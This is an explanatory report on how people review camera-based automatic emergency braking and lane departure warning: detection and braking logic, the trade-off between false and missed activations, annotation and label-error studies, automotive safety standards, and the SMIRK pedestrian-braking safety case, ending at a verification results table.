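# Human review of camera-based emergency braking and lane departure warning in cars

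## How the two systems turn camera images into braking or a warning

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car without driver input when it predicts an imminent collision. Lane departure warning (LDW) alerts the driver when the car is about to leave its lane unintentionally, but does not steer. Both are used in ordinary cars driven by people. The European Union has required AEB on newly registered cars since July 2024, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025).

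People who check these functions do most of their work before and after the drive, and what they can check depends on how the software makes decisions. Some steps are rules written by an engineer, which other engineers can read. Others are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Reviewers learn very little from reading the millions of numbers inside a network, so they have to test it instead.

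### From image to brake command

An AEB system detects objects in the camera image, tracks them over several frames, predicts trajectories, checks for a collision and, if it predicts one, sends a brake command. Carmakers rarely publish their braking code, but research groups publish theirs. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a camera-only AEB module, built for a driving simulator, that is small enough to follow from end to end.

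The module passes the newest front-camera frame to a neural detector up to ten times a second. The detector outputs a box around each object, a class such as "person" or "truck", and a confidence score. The module keeps only boxes that score above 0.5 and belong to one of seven traffic classes. The braking logic after this step is hand-written, but it checks for obstacles along a planned path that comes from a separate neural driving program.

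A single image contains no distances, so the software calculates them from geometry. It assumes that the middle of each box's bottom edge touches a flat road and calculates how far away that point is. It then ignores everything more than 1.3 m to either side of the planned path. The gap, *d*, is the distance to the nearest remaining object. The tracking step then fits a straight line through the last second of gap measurements to get the closing speed, *c*. It needs at least six measurements and starts again if the detector loses the object for a frame, which causes a delay of about half a second.

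Prediction here amounts to assuming that the closing speed stays the same. The collision check is two lines of arithmetic:

*g* = *d* − 2.5 m − (0.4 s × *c*)

*a* = *c*² / 2*g*

The margin *g* is the distance left for braking after subtracting 2.5 m of clearance and the distance closed during a 0.4 s delay. The value *a* is the constant deceleration that would bring the closing speed to zero within that margin. The module brakes when *a* exceeds 3 m/s² or when no margin remains.

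Other systems predict in more detail. Betschinske and Peters, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wrote a simplified AEB that runs on traffic recorded by drones, so it takes object positions from the recorded data instead of detecting them with a car's camera. The software uses current speed, acceleration and rate of turn to project the paths of the car and every nearby road user five seconds ahead. If two outlines touch, it predicts a collision. Braking becomes possible only once that prediction has persisted for more than 0.3 s.

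In both designs, people wrote the braking logic, and this is still common in production. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) places convolutional networks, the standard neural networks for images, in the perception layer that supplies data to AEB and lane functions. *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based production system at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that picks one "focal target" and then applies time and motion conditions to it.

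The decision to brake can also be learned, however. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), also from Li Auto, describes a network trained to make that decision. The network takes 60 frames of positions, speeds, accelerations and headings for the car and the objects around it, rather than images, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. The car brakes when the score passes a threshold. Li Auto has installed this network in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, so a reviewer there has to deal with learned behaviour in both object detection and the judgement of danger. Training still uses a hand-written rule, which discards any machine-made label that is highly confident of danger when a simple calculation puts the collision more than ten seconds away.

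### What radar adds

Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, while a camera is better at telling a pedestrian from a signpost. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that many cars combine the two. Radar helps because distances calculated from the flat-road geometry above are sensitive to camera tilt. For a camera 1.3 m above the road, a tilt of a sixth of a degree can turn a true 40 m into a calculated 44 m, and closing speed is calculated from changes in that same unreliable estimate.

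Some designs use radar to find obstacles and the camera to confirm them. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, fitted a golf cart with a radar that detects and tracks obstacles. An object must appear in three consecutive radar updates, which removes most ghost returns (echoes that don't correspond to a real object). Software then crops the camera image to the area where the radar located the object, measures how much of that area consists of edges, and confirms the obstacle if there are enough. The system doesn't use a neural network.

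*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. The process starts when radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision. One neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and another checks whether the image resembles the training data. Written rules then reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes all of these checks. Each added check prevents some unnecessary braking but can also reject a real pedestrian.

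### From lane markings to an alert

Lane departure warning involves fewer steps. Software finds the lane markings, works out where the car is between them and how fast it is drifting, estimates when it will cross the line, and sounds an alert if that moment is close.

None of this requires a neural network. MathWorks' *Lane Departure Warning System*, a worked example from an engineering software company, finds straight lines in the image with a classical method, the Hough transform. It smooths their positions from frame to frame and warns when a line comes too near the bottom centre of the image. Newer designs tend to replace the line-finding step and keep the rest. In the *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026), a network marks the lane pixels, then ordinary edge and line detection follows, and the warning depends on whether a lane line enters a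 fixed box in the image. The network in *Lightweight Spatiotemporal Highway Lane Detection via 3D-ResNet and PINet with ROI-Aware Attention* (2026) processes several frames at once, which can help when a passing car briefly hides a marking.

A fixed box responds only to position, and in a single frame a car running steadily close to the line can look the same as one swerving across it. Time to line crossing, which is the distance from the wheel to the line divided by the sideways speed, distinguishes the two. A car travelling at 100 km/h and pointing one degree off the direction of the lane drifts sideways at about 0.5 m/s, so a wheel 0.4 m from the line will reach it in roughly 0.8 s. Bends complicate the calculation because both the lane and the car's path curve. The patent *System and Method for Lane Departure Warning with Ego Motion and Vision* therefore blends two estimates of the path's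 curvature, computes crossing times for several points on the vehicle, and compares a combination of those times with a threshold.

The definition of LDW depends on whether the driver means to leave the lane, which the camera cannot measure, so engineers use rules to guess. Production systems typically give no warning when the turn signal is on, when the car is below a set speed (often 60 km/h) or when the bend is too sharp for reliable detection, according to IEEE's *Lane Departure Warning Systems*. Volvo Cars' *Lane Departure Warning (LDW)* adds that a foot on the brake or a quick movement of the steering wheel can suppress the alert. These rules are sensible, but they will sometimes suppress a warning the driver needs or allow one when the driver is leaving the lane on purpose.

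### Correct, false, missed and delayed activations

An activation is one occasion on which the function brakes or warns the driver. A correct activation is needed and comes in time. A false activation is unnecessary braking or an unnecessary warning. A missed activation occurs when the driver needs braking or a warning and the function does nothing. A delayed activation occurs when braking is needed but begins too late.

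Researchers usually classify each event by whether the system triggered and whether the situation required it. This classification doesn't account for delay, so a car that brakes 0.2 s before impact would count as a success. Hao and colleagues therefore label delayed triggers separately. One cause they describe is in the tracking step, where their production system checks how long an object has been tracked before relying on it. If the tracker loses the object and gives it a new identity, that check starts again, and the car brakes late even though the detector had found the object earlier.

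A reviewer can find false and delayed activations in the system's log. Missed activations leave no entry, so finding them takes a crash report, a test with a known answer or a search through ordinary driving data. Even trained engineers watching the same replay do not always agree on what counts as a "required" activation.

In their hazard analysis for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as somewhat more severe than unnecessary emergency braking. But they judged that the driver can often prevent the collision by braking, while unnecessary emergency braking is almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft that reproduces the United Nations regulation on AEB, also warns against false reactions frequent enough to "encourage the driver to switch the system off".

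### A worked example

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, which gives the time left before impact if neither party changes speed. The simplified Darmstadt AEB brakes partially when TTC falls below 1.6 s and fully when it falls below 0.6 s. Betschinske and Peters chose these thresholds for a research tool that had to be simple, so the thresholds illustrate the principle but do not describe any current car.

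At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second, so it travels about 22 m towards a stationary object in 1.6 s and about 8.3 m in 0.6 s. If only the full braking happens, at 9 m/s², a deceleration that the UN text associates with a dry road and good grip, the car needs 10.7 m to stop but has only 8.3 m. It therefore hits the object at about 24 km/h. The table repeats this calculation for other starting points, on the generous assumption that the brakes reach full force at once.

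| TTC when full braking begins | Distance left | Result from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Stops 3.2 m short |
| 0.8 s | 11.1 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.6 s | 8.3 m | Impact at about 24 km/h |
| 0.4 s | 5.6 m | Impact at about 35 km/h |

At 24 km/h, a delay of two tenths of a second is the difference between a near miss and a collision. Losing track of an object or confirming it slowly can easily cause a delay that long.

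If partial braking delivers 4 m/s² (an assumed figure) from 22 m onwards, the car slows to about 25 km/h by the time TTC reaches 0.6 s, and full braking then stops it about 1.5 m short of the object. But if the object appears late, as when a child steps out from behind a van, there may be no time for partial braking.

The two-stage pattern comes from an early commercial system, Mercedes-Benz's PRE-SAFE Brake. *Reward 2010* (2010), from the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP, describes partial braking about one and a half seconds before the collision and maximum braking only once the system has determined that a collision is unavoidable. The design therefore allowed for an impact at reduced speed. The simulator module of Hiratsuka and colleagues brakes much earlier. At 50 km/h, its formula starts braking about 40 m from a stationary object, or 2.9 s before impact at that speed.

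### Why fewer false activations mean later braking

The earlier rule causes more false braking, because at 2.9 s most apparent collisions are not going to happen. The pedestrian stops at the kerb, the car ahead finishes its turn, or the driver brakes. Waiting lets these cases resolve themselves and gives the perception system more frames in which to drop a phantom object. A lower TTC threshold, a longer confirmation time, a higher required confidence score and a narrower corridor all reduce false braking in the same way, by requiring more evidence before the car brakes. That evidence takes time to gather, and for some real hazards it arrives too late or not at all.

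Hiratsuka and colleagues measured this by replaying detections from simulated drives, 41 that had ended in a frontal collision and 62 without incident. With loose settings, the module braked at least a second before impact in 36 of the 41 collisions, but it also braked in 38 of the 62 harmless drives. Many false activations came from cars parked along the kerb, whose boxes overlapped the planned path. The researchers trimmed the boxes, narrowed the corridor from 1.6 m to 1.3 m on each side and required six measurements instead of four. False braking then fell to 19 drives, but timely braking also fell, to 29 collisions. In another three collisions the module braked between half a second and a second before impact, and in the remaining nine it braked later or not at all.

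The narrower corridor missed some obstacles. When the team inspected the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in one full simulator run, it found that six involved obstacles about 2 m to the side that had entered the corridor too late or never. The module also raised the number of scenes in which the car was hit from behind from 15 to 25 out of 150. The team built the module for a competition that did not count those impacts as the car's fault, so the scoring favoured eager braking. The team also tuned the settings on the same scenes it used for testing, and the rates are weak evidence about real roads, although the direction of the trade-off carries over.

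Akula and colleagues found the same trade-off between missed obstacles and false confirmations when they varied the share of edge pixels needed to confirm a radar object. They tested the check on 159 image patches that contained an obstacle and 158 that did not. At a threshold of 2.5%, it missed one obstacle and wrongly confirmed 80 empty patches. At 8%, it missed 29 obstacles and wrongly confirmed 24 empty patches. They used the 2.5% threshold on the cart, which braked in all three staged drives where an object stood near its path but outside it.

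Changing the braking threshold only trades collision mitigation against unnecessary braking, while better perception or training can improve both. Wang and colleagues used Li Auto's simulations to score systems out of 100 on collision mitigation and on avoiding unnecessary braking. The company's rule-based system scored 47.5 and 96.2, and their final network scored 67.8 and 97.7. Several simpler training methods raised the mitigation score but considerably lowered the other, to as little as 81.7. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which the car brakes, even with the final network.

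### Where people can review the system

Nobody can approve each braking decision. In the worked example the whole episode lasts 1.6 s, and a person asked for permission would have to take in the scene, understand it and answer before the car had covered 22 m. The software repeats its calculation 10 to 25 times a second in the systems described here, nearly always concluding that it should do nothing. An LDW alert with 0.8 s to the line leaves no more room. Human review therefore happens at other points:

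- Annotators label the images and recorded events that developers use for training and testing. Wang and colleagues observed that annotators with different tolerance for risk disagree about when braking should begin.
- Engineers and independent assessors examine the safety evidence before release. The procedure that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK's neural component produces 34 separate items of it.
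- Reviewers judge recorded activations, from test drives or from customers' cars. Li Auto had people check every trigger from the first 10 million km of its new network, during which the software logged its decisions without touching the brakes.
- Investigators at carmakers and safety authorities study defect reports, which begin with complaints and crashes.
- The driver responds while the car is moving, and can override AEB by steering or by pressing the accelerator hard. With LDW the driver's response is the entire effect, because an alert that nobody acts on leaves the car drifting exactly as before.

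## Human labels: what the detectors are trained and tested on

A neural detector learns to recognize pedestrians from images in which annotators have marked them. Engineers then run it on other images and compare the boxes it draws with the annotators' boxes, which they treat as correct and call ground truth. Mistakes in the training labels can cause the detector to make errors, and the same kind of mistake in the test labels can hide those errors.

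### Deciding what the images must contain

Before labelling begins, engineers have to decide which images they need and how accurate the labels must be. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), from Bosch and the University of York, derived both from a safety requirement. They considered a self-driving car approaching a British pedestrian crossing in daylight. The same kind of derivation would work for an AEB camera, although AEB brakes at the last moment and this car stops comfortably.

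They began with a requirement for the whole car: it shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They assumed a speed of 60 km/h and braking that slows the car by 20 km/h every second, and estimated a stopping distance of around 50 m. Braking at that rate takes only 25 m, so their figure leaves room for about 1.5 s of travel before the brakes come on, although the paper does not explain it that way.

The detector must identify pedestrians on the crossing, or within a metre of it, from 50 m away. It may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five, because the next component ignores single-frame changes. It must also place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.

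The team used this to derive 14 requirements for the data. The images must come from a camera like the car's own and show British crossings. They must cover a range of weather, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people and camera faults such as a scratched lens, without under-representing any class. Three requirements concern the labels. Every pedestrian must have a correct label, the box must contain the whole person, and it may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. If a label cuts off an outstretched arm, a detector could be off by more than 50 cm and still appear to pass.

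Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public set of street videos, against the list and concluded that it was not sufficient. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they didn't include Britain's pelican crossings. They also lacked fog and running pedestrians, and most of the people in the images were much less than 50 m away. The documentation gave little information about how anyone had checked the boxes.

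The list helps expose gaps like these, but applying it still takes judgement, because five of the requirements ask for a "sufficient" range of something and give no number. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, are more sceptical. Writing about factories, they consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a network, and recommend repeated rounds of data collection, testing and repair. In their view, the training data represent the specification. If they are right, annotators write part of it whenever they decide what counts as a person.

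### Choosing frames and writing instructions

Two research groups have interviewed people who do this work. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation firm, then held a workshop with 25 practitioners from the Swedish car industry. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 people at six companies and four research institutes, and sorted the problems the interviewees described into 18 types. The same group's *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) used those interviews to study labelling instructions. These studies describe the problems practitioners find troublesome but don't measure how many labels are wrong.

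The first problem is that teams collect more images than they can label. Some could label only 20% of their images, so they had to choose which ones. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described picking the images on which the current detector is least certain. This directs effort towards hard scenes but misses any scene that the detector gets wrong with high confidence. Interviewees in the later study also complained that most datasets show sunny conditions.

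The interviews and the workshop produced similar findings about annotation instructions. An interviewee at a carmaker worried less about boxes that were two pixels off than about annotators giving the same type of object different classes in different images, because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". Workshop participants ranked consistency as the most pressing annotation problem, though it received only about 5 of the 31 votes, and pixel precision received none.

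Two years later, problems with rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of Saeeda and colleagues' 19 interviews. Annotators had instructions to mark "relevant" pedestrians, but the instructions didn't define relevance. Nobody had settled whether a person on a scooter or a construction worker counted. Adding a rule for every such case makes the guidelines long, and one annotation expert objected to guidelines that ran to 140 pages. Several interviewees also said that annotators often don't know what the labels are for, which makes it hard to fill gaps in the rules sensibly.

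### Three hard cases

A person pushing a bicycle is on foot but looks a lot like a cyclist, so annotators asked only "Is this a pedestrian?" each have to invent a rule. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) split the question in two when they relabelled pedestrians in KITTI, a public dataset recorded from a car in and around Karlsruhe. Annotators first said whether the box contained a real human, and then whether that person was walking or standing, riding, or sitting. Eleven people answered each question, and the researchers multiplied the share who saw a human by the share who chose walking or standing to get a pedestrian score. If all 11 see a human and 8 choose walking or standing, the score is 0.73. The team used cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8, so this box would count as a pedestrian under the first but not the second.

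When one object partly hides another, which is called occlusion, annotators can box only the visible part or estimate the outline of the whole body. The choice affects the distance estimate because the simulator module described earlier assumes that the bottom of the box touches the road. Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 m away and a parked car hides the lowest 50 cm of her legs. If the detector has learned to box only visible parts, software that makes this assumption with a camera 1.3 m above the road will place her at 32.5 m.

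Annotators usually label a lane marking by clicking points along it, which software joins into a line, because lane markings don't fit in boxes. The instructions have to specify whether the label continues through the gaps in a dashed line and through stretches where the paint has worn away. Repainted roads are harder to label because the old line may still show beside the new one, and a single frame may not be enough to tell which applies. Annotators can disagree even on a clean line. If one traces the left edge of a 15 cm marking and another traces the right, the difference between their labels amounts to 0.3 s of warning time for a car drifting at 0.5 m/s.

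### First label, second check, audit

Careful labelling is slow. In Penquitt and colleagues' KITTI study, annotators spent about 104 s finding and drawing each box, and another 125 s checking it. Heyn and colleagues mention industry time limits such as 20 s for an entire image. Industrial annotators are presumably faster than crowd workers, but 20 s leaves them little time to search the shadows between parked cars.

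A second person usually checks at least some of the labels. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), which covers fields other than driving, warns that reviewers who check one annotator's work at a time soon form an opinion of that annotator, and may then let errors through or reject acceptable labels. This practical advice isn't backed by a measured effect, but it is a good reason to mix annotators' work before review.

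A reviewer then audits a random sample of the finished labels. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described a cut in manual checks from 10% to 5% under time pressure. Such a cut hardly matters for common errors, since even a small sample will contain some, but it makes rare errors easier to miss. If a large batch contains 20 bad labels of half-hidden pedestrians, a 10% audit will miss all of them about 12% of the time, and a 5% audit about 36% of the time. An auditor who looks only at existing boxes will also miss every pedestrian without one, so finding those pedestrians requires a fresh search of the whole image.

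When an audit finds a fault, the team has to correct the affected batches and usually the instructions too. Interviewees wanted a record of which version of the rules each batch followed, and one said that a problem had been impossible to trace to its source without one. Another said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. The most common complaint about completeness in Saeeda and colleagues' study was that findings never reached the annotators, who kept making the same mistakes.

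### Overlap, precision, recall and agreement

To decide whether a detector has found a labelled object, engineers measure how far the two boxes overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

Suppose the label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A common threshold is 0.5, so this detection passes. If the box is 15 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.45 and the detection fails. For a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide, an error of 4 pixels makes the detection fail. The York limit on label size is much stricter than this threshold, because a box 10% too large in both dimensions still has an IoU of 0.83 with the ideal one.

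Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a label, and recall is the share of labels that the detector matched. A detector with low precision tends to make the car brake when nothing is there, and one with low recall tends to miss pedestrians.

Agreement rates compare annotators with each other. A simple percentage can flatter them, so many teams use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

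κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each label 90% of boxes as pedestrians, they would agree on 82% of boxes by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. High agreement also doesn't guarantee correct labels, because two people can follow the same bad instruction.

### How many labels are wrong

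Penquitt and colleagues checked 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Excluding very small figures, doubtful cases and regions that KITTI's makers had marked as unlabelled, 97 pedestrians had no label and another 109 had a badly placed one. The researchers report this as an error rate of at least 18%. Half of the researchers worked at Quality Match, which sells label checking, but the team has released the corrected labels for others to inspect.

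In a later and larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets, two of them street scenes. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI and by 5% in Cityscapes, a set of images from mostly German cities. Expert reviewers then searched samples of the images for objects that were still unlabelled. They estimated that 41.5% of visible objects were missing from KITTI's original labels and 11.6% from the new ones. For Cityscapes the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

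Much of the high KITTI figure comes from the dataset makers' decision to leave some regions unlabelled. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, missing labels came to 2.4% of the original total in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. In KITTI's images, an adult is about 40 pixels tall at 30 m and 25 at 50 m. The stricter count therefore covers most of what AEB needs at 50 km/h, but it leaves out adults at the 50 m that the York requirement specifies, and children at somewhat shorter distances. Neither study relabelled lane markings, so these rates don't apply to LDW.

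### When the test label is wrong

In a hypothetical test set with 100 pedestrians, annotators labelled 90. A detector draws 84 boxes, 80 around labelled pedestrians and 4 around unlabelled ones.

| | Compared with the labels | Compared with the actual scene |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 80 | 84 |
| False detections | 4 | 0 |
| Missed pedestrians | 10 | 16 |
| Precision | 95% | 100% |
| Recall | 89% | 84% |

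Four correct detections count as errors, and six real misses go uncounted. The second effect is more dangerous because annotators and detectors are likely to overlook the same people, such as those who are small, dark or half hidden. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) write more generally in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that poor labels, whether from people, sensors or algorithms, can lead engineers to overestimate or underestimate a network's performance.

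Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 results show how large the effect can be. They scored six detectors on average precision, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. On KITTI, the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 with the original labels to 39.4 with the new ones, probably because some detections counted as false under the original labels were real objects. YOLOv8-L, one of the detectors trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. The researchers suspect a bias towards the original training data, which would make sense if the network had learned to ignore what KITTI's annotators ignored. Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI, although the researchers describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across datasets.

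### Labels drawn by a model and corrected by people

To save time, a team can have a model draw the first boxes. Annotators then accept, move, relabel or delete each one and add any that are missing. The people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed favoured this as support for annotators, provided that people still handled the difficult cases. But one interviewee complained that annotators trusted the tools too much and that labels were approved without proper checking.

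A pedestrian the model missed is much easier for a reviewer to overlook than a wrong box, which is visible on the screen. Penquitt and colleagues tested how much a detector's suggestions leave out by using them to look for errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. Of 330 missing or misplaced labels, one detector's suggestions covered 186 and another's covered 260. Under looser conditions, which included smaller figures, the suggestions missed up to 66% of the errors. Correcting labels by asking annotators only "Is this a pedestrian?" introduced more errors than it removed.

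The closest evidence from street images on whether annotators accept wrong suggestions comes from the 2026 relabelling, in which Penquitt and colleagues compared answers given with and without a proposed class. In Cityscapes, the proposal raised the average share of votes for that class by 6.1 percentage points, but in KITTI it had no such effect. However, the proposals came from other people and many were correct, so the comparison measures how much a suggestion influences annotators, not how often they accept a wrong one.

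The best experiment on that question comes from outside driving. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested carbon-emission figures against tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Participants who had to correct errors as well as flag them accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. Redrawing a box is also extra work, so people labelling images are probably tempted to accept wrong boxes too, although trained annotators may resist this better than members of the public.

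*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, is slightly more reassuring. Annotators left only 24.2% of the model's suggested segments unchanged. But they deleted none, and some of the segments they adjusted may be ones they would never have marked on their own.

None of these experiments planted wrong model-made boxes in road scenes and counted how many the annotators failed to correct. An annotation team could do this cheaply with its own staff, since it would know which boxes were wrong. It could also have people label part of the test set from scratch, without seeing the model's suggestions. Otherwise a pedestrian missed by the labelling model may also be missing from the test labels, and a new detector that misses the same pedestrian will not be marked down.

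## Building a safety case for a pedestrian detector

Even with perfect labels, a detector's score on a test set doesn't establish that a car using it is acceptably safe. Someone must also decide which errors matter, how many are tolerable and whether the test images resemble real roads. Developers set out those decisions in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such an argument holds only in its specified context. For example, a good safety case for dry country roads doesn't establish that the detector is acceptably safe in a city at night.

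### Standards for faults, for weak performance and for AI

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers faults such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. Engineers list the hazardous events a fault could cause and rate each on three scales, which Abbaspour and colleagues summarize. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Most low-risk combinations are labeled QM, for "quality management", and have no ASIL.

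Controllability strongly affects an event's ASIL. An event rated S3 and E4 is ASIL B if drivers can easily control it and ASIL D if they can't. A missed pedestrian can therefore receive a lower level than needless braking, because the driver can still brake for the pedestrian. The lower level is reasonable only if drivers are attentive.

A pedestrian detector can also fail without any fault. The camera and software can run as designed, and the network can still fail to recognize a person in a dark coat. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers this problem. Engineers test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They then estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario they haven't found, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the function or restrict its use. The standard offers several principles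 for that decision, such as requiring that the safety benefit outweigh any new risk, but people still have to choose one and express it in numbers.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn against treating a QM label as proof that a component is harmless. Their example is perception software that misclassifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving. In their fault analysis, they gave the function a QM label because the driver remains responsible for the car, but in their SOTIF analysis they found that the same error could cause severe injuries. They assumed the size of the remaining risk instead of measuring it, so the example illustrates the procedure and isn't evidence about a particular car.

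The newest document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies to safety-related AI in series-production vehicles. It covers inadequate AI outputs as well as design errors and hardware faults. Parts of it deal with the life cycle of datasets, the choice between virtual and physical testing, evaluation of the safety argument, and periodic re-evaluation once cars are on the road. It doesn't go into the details of deep neural networks, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

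### How AMLAS organizes the argument

A developer who has read all three standards still has to work out what evidence to collect for a particular network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a method for this. It has six stages:

1. Define what the machine-learning component must do to keep the whole system safe.
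2. Translate this into requirements that engineers can test a model against.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Install the model in the system and test them together.

Each stage produces evidence and ends with an argument, which engineers usually draw as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, for example that the detector meets its safety requirements in its operational design domain. Narrower claims sit below it, and evidence such as test reports is at the bottom. Side notes record assumptions and context. A reviewer can follow each branch down to see whether it ends in evidence, but even a well-organized tree can rely on a poor test.

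### How independent reviewers must be

AMLAS requires a verification step that is independent of development. ISO 26262 goes further and grades the independence of the people who review safety documents. At the lowest grade, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. At the next, the reviewer must not report to the author's direct superior. At the strictest, the reviewer must come from outside the responsible department, with separate management and resources and no stake in the decision to release the product. The strictest grade applies to the review of the hazard analysis at every ASIL and to the final safety assessment of an ASIL D function.

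These rules address pressure from deadlines and managers. They allow a carmaker to use its own staff even at the strictest grade, and they can't ensure that a reviewer understands neural networks.

### SMIRK: from hazards to numbers

Carmakers rarely publish safety cases. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian AEB system described earlier, together with its code, data and test reports. The team came from Swedish companies and research institutes.

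The SMIRK team first had to choose an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and it chose an easy one. SMIRK operates on single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The domain includes no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. The team kept the domain this small so that it could complete a whole safety case.

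At a workshop, people from every participating organization then identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking. The team used these to write a single system requirement, that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

The team split this sentence into two requirements for the detector. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar shows an object less than four seconds from collision. The "only if" became a requirement to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. The second translation is questionable, because a traffic cone might resemble the training data closely enough to be accepted, and a real pedestrian might not.

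The four-second figure came from PeVi, an older pedestrian warning system whose architecture SMIRK follows, and the team checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range in most of the detector's requirements. Within that range the detector must find pedestrians with 93% accuracy, place them within 50 cm of their true position and process at least ten images a second.

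The 93% accuracy threshold came from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could reach it, but that doesn't show that the threshold is safe. Borg and colleagues don't calculate how many collisions 93% accuracy would lead to, and an assessor of a real car would want to see that calculation.

### Eight people and five shapes

The team adapted its data requirements from the York list for pedestrian crossings discussed in the previous section. It replaced the vague word "sufficient" with more specific requirements, such as that the data include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m and at every speed up to 15 km/h.

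All the images came from a commercial simulator, ESI's Pro-SiVIC, which also supplied exact labels, so there were no human annotators. The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The team also made 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road.

The team chose the proportions of men, women and children by starting from Swedish statistics on pedestrian deaths, in which 57% of the victims were men and 31% women, and then raising the share of women for fairness. The final set was 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children.

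The team used different human figures for training, internal testing and final verification. The detector, a standard network called YOLOv5, was trained on two men and one woman, plus some cylinders as examples of things that aren't pedestrians. Developers tested it internally on another man and another woman. The final verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This separation is a sensible precaution, because a network tested on the same figures it was trained on might score well by memorizing their clothes.

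After training, the developers set the confidence score above which a detection counts. They chose 0.448 because it kept false detections within the limit, with some margin, on the validation part of the development data.

### What the tests found

The verification set had 208,884 images. This table gives the main results for the detector alone, then with the anomaly detector switched on.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
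|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
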